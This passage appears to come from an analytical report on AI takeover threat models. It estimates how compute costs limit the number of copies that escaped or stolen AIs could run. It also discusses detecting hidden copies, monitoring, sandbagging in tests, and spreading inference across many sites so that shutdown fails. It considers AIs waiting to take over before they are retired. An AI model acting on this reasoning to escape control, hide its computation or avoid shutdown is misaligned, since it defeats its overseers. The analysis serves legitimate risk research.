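The earlier estimate of 20,000 human-equivalents assumed that the first expert-level AI would cost $3,000 an hour to run. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, each copy needs the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 could run 16,000 copies at once. Running Karnofsky's 300 million copies at that cost would take nearly 19,000 times as much hardware.

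The table below compares the report's main estimates with 5 billion people of working age. Epoch's figure and the estimate of 20,000 count human working hours, while the others count copies that can run around the clock.

| Estimate | Number | People of working age for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's copies | 300 million | 17 |
| Epoch's digital workers on OpenAI's 2025 hardware | 7 million | 710 |
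| Llama-sized example | 690,000 | 7,200 |
| Expert-level AI at ten times human cost | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Llama-sized example with 100 times the thinking | 6,900 | 720,000 |

At the bottom of this range, there would be too few copies to win by outnumbering their opponents. In the "dry tinder" scenario, an AI that escaped into a world full of chips also could not multiply quickly if every new copy needed another thousand chips.

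An escaped AI might not be able to pay for its copies either. A copy that costs $3,000 an hour and does work worth $300 loses $2,700 an hour, so the number of copies would shrink unless somebody else paid. If the cost fell to $30, each copy's hourly profit would pay for nine more copies for an hour, and growth could be very fast. While thinking remains expensive, escaped AIs would have to rely on the few activities that earn far more than an expert's wages, such as successful trading or large thefts.

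A stolen model would cost the same to run. A criminal group would spend about $26 million a year renting 1,000 H100s to run one expert-level copy. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that stealing a model mainly saves the cost of training one of the same quality, and that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. After two years, the theft would save only a sixteenth as much. His example assumes that developers have stopped increasing training computation. If training runs keep growing, each new model is expensive to reproduce when it first appears, so stealing it is worth more.

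A thief may also miss most of the later fall in prices, because developers have cut costs largely by training new models and the thief has only the old one. A group that could train a cheaper model itself would have less need to steal one.

Copies that each need many chips should be easier to find and cut off, but only if somebody is looking for them. A thousand chips is an ordinary order for a large cloud company, so it would raise suspicion only if the company checked who its customers were and what they were running. Inside a developer's data center, hidden copies would have to take computation from other work, and 1,000 missing chips per copy would be harder to explain than one.

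Monitoring becomes only partly easier. Human reviewers have fewer finished tasks to check, but each comes with a much longer chain of reasoning. Automated monitors have just as much text to check, because the hardware generates as many tokens as before.

Ord hopes that researchers could study the first human-level systems before those systems transform society. Whether they could depends on how long the scarcity lasts, which would be one to two years on measured trends. That is enough time for many experiments, though a model that hid its abilities in tests could waste much of it. The time would also help only if the developer told outsiders that it had such a system.

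### A few very capable systems

Letting AIs think for longer revives the older concern that they could become far more intelligent than people. If a few such systems could take over by themselves, the world would be in danger before there were enough copies for Karnofsky's scenario.

Forethought gives the example of using 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a few important tasks. By Ord's rule of thumb, that is equivalent to about 3,000 times as much pre-training. Ord warns that current techniques usually stop helping long before that point, so the 3,000 figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Even a much smaller gain could matter if it let the AI succeed at a task it would otherwise fail.

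Several of Karnofsky's steps are of this kind. To escape, the AIs may need to find only one good security hole. A single political leader or company director could be a more useful ally than thousands of ordinary people. A population of copies that could not run an economy might still have plenty of computation for tasks like these. OpenAI's hardware in 2025, for example, could have supported hundreds of thousands of long hacking attempts a day.

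Other steps in a takeover would still require many copies. Building factories, running an army of robots and governing a hostile population each involve a huge number of separate tasks, and thinking longer about one task does little to complete the others. A few brilliant systems might therefore escape and gain powerful allies long before they could hold power against determined resistance. They would need those allies, or a weapon that made resistance impossible, to make up for their small numbers.

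Training works best with all the chips in one data center, but Ord points out that developers can spread inference across locations much more easily. He expects this to make it harder for governments to track powerful models by watching the largest data centers. Governments would also lose some influence over developers that no longer needed approval for a giant power plant. Nobody could stop hostile AIs running at many sites by closing just one. If the copies were divided equally among 100 sites and people found and closed ten, 90% of the copies would keep running.

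The chips running a single copy need to be close together because they have to exchange results many times for each token. Separate attempts at the same problem don't need such fast connections, so they could run in different countries. A system that thinks in one very long chain is therefore easier to shut down than one that tries thousands of approaches in parallel.

AIs that wanted to take over could also wait until thinking took little compute and their numbers grew. Karnofsky's comparison with revolutions suggests that they would. But waiting would also be risky for them, because developers replace their models often. If an AI waited two years, its developer might retire it and give its chips to a successor with different aims.
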